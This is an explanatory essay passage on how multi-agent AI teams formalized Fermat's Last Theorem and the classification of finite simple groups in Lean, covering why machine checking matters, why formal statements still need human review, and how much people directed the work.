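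Review alone would not have been enough at this scale. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a 0.1% chance of being false, about 30 would be false on average, and there would be practically no chance that all were true. A single false theorem could break the proof.

Checking each theorem separately also leaves a gap. Suppose one agent proves lemma A by assuming B, and another proves B by assuming A. Both proofs are valid given their assumptions, but neither lemma has been established. This is like Heng's loops, in which every pair of views agrees but the whole doesn't. Prove2Me checked statements one at a time, so the team planned a separate recheck that would recompile the whole tree and confirm that it contained no circles. (Lean can also have bugs: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a bogus proof appear valid.)

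Checkers can catch old human errors as well as new ones made by agents. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that a key claim in a 1986 proof of this theorem fails for one group, and that Axiom repaired the argument with help from two experts on the classification. Mathematicians could still rely on the theorem despite the error in that proof.

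### The statement still has to mean what people intended

Lean also deals with ambiguity between agents. During the Fermat run, a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors because two different things in Lean's main mathematical library share the name Gamma, and the agent had to specify which one it meant. By contrast, an agent that reads "clean up" may pick one meaning without noticing that there is another.

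But Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose someone wrote Fermat's Last Theorem so that it covered only values of n greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number is in that range, so the statement would be true only because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Every agent could agree on the statement's formal meaning, and the proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

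To rule this out, people need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 13 million lines. If an intermediate lemma doesn't mean quite what its name suggests, the final theorem still follows as long as every proof is valid. The check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because stating it takes only basic arithmetic. A person wrote the one-line goal, and software confirmed that it matched the statement already in Lean's library.

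The classification is harder to state because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, each of which needs a correct definition. In a discussion among Lean users (Lean Zulip, 2024), Johan Commelin wanted people to write this statement by hand even if AI did the proofs. One reason, given by Testa (2026) in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, is that AI-written definitions and statements are more likely to miss the intended meaning than those written by people, who tend to spot such errors quickly.

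Definitions can also conflict between texts written by people. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes another project on the classification, led from Tsinghua University. Its system resolved one such conflict between two classic sources. When the system finds something doubtful, it pauses and asks a person.

Once people have settled the definitions, other projects can reuse them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a checked version of a 7,500-page reference on geometry. Agents can import its definitions directly, so they use the same formal definition instead of each interpreting a description of it, as they would with an ordinary shared vocabulary. Each definition links back to the text that mathematicians already know, which helps people check that it is the right one.

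### How much people directed the work

All of these teams started from existing work. The Fermat agents followed a published proof and built on Lean's library and files from earlier human projects. During the run, people wrote no mathematics other than the goal, but they sometimes set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one of the main theorems soon.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with a newer model and a much larger team. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They coordinated through a shared database and ordinary software tools. But they started with much more, including lemmas the first team had already proved.

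| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| What people supplied at the start | The final statement | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence outline and 47 proved lemmas | A plan with 108 milestones |
| What people did during the run | Set occasional priorities | No steering | Directed the agents |

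The second run shows that a large team can coordinate with general tools once it has a clear list of statements to prove, but not that the team could have worked out the right statements and definitions by itself. The classification involved the most human direction. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and credits eight of them with mathematical contributions.

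### Which other tasks have such a checker?

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Someone first has to write down exactly what the program should do, just as a theorem has to be stated before it can be proved. Most software has only tests, which cover the cases someone thought to include. Such tests missed the pricing error in Xia and colleagues' shop.

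Outside mathematics and software, checking often depends on judgement. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, but a reader must decide whether it supports a claim, and the LLM judge in Fan and colleagues' tests sometimes disagreed with people about this. An agent that reviews its teammates' work can be much less reliable, as the verifiers in TeamBench were. A forecast may be impossible to check until the event has happened.

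Proofs also suit teams of agents because the work divides into well-defined pieces. An agent takes a statement and returns a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof is valid. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that similar teams could negotiate a contract or run a department.

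Part of the staging task has a strong checker. Before the database agent empties anything, the harness can restore the backup to a spare database and compare every row with the original, so it doesn't have to rely on the storage agent's report that the backup finished. No program can determine whether "clean up" means emptying the tables or repairing them, because that depends on what the company wants. But if the company writes "every table must have zero rows" or "no table may contain duplicate rows", software can check that too.
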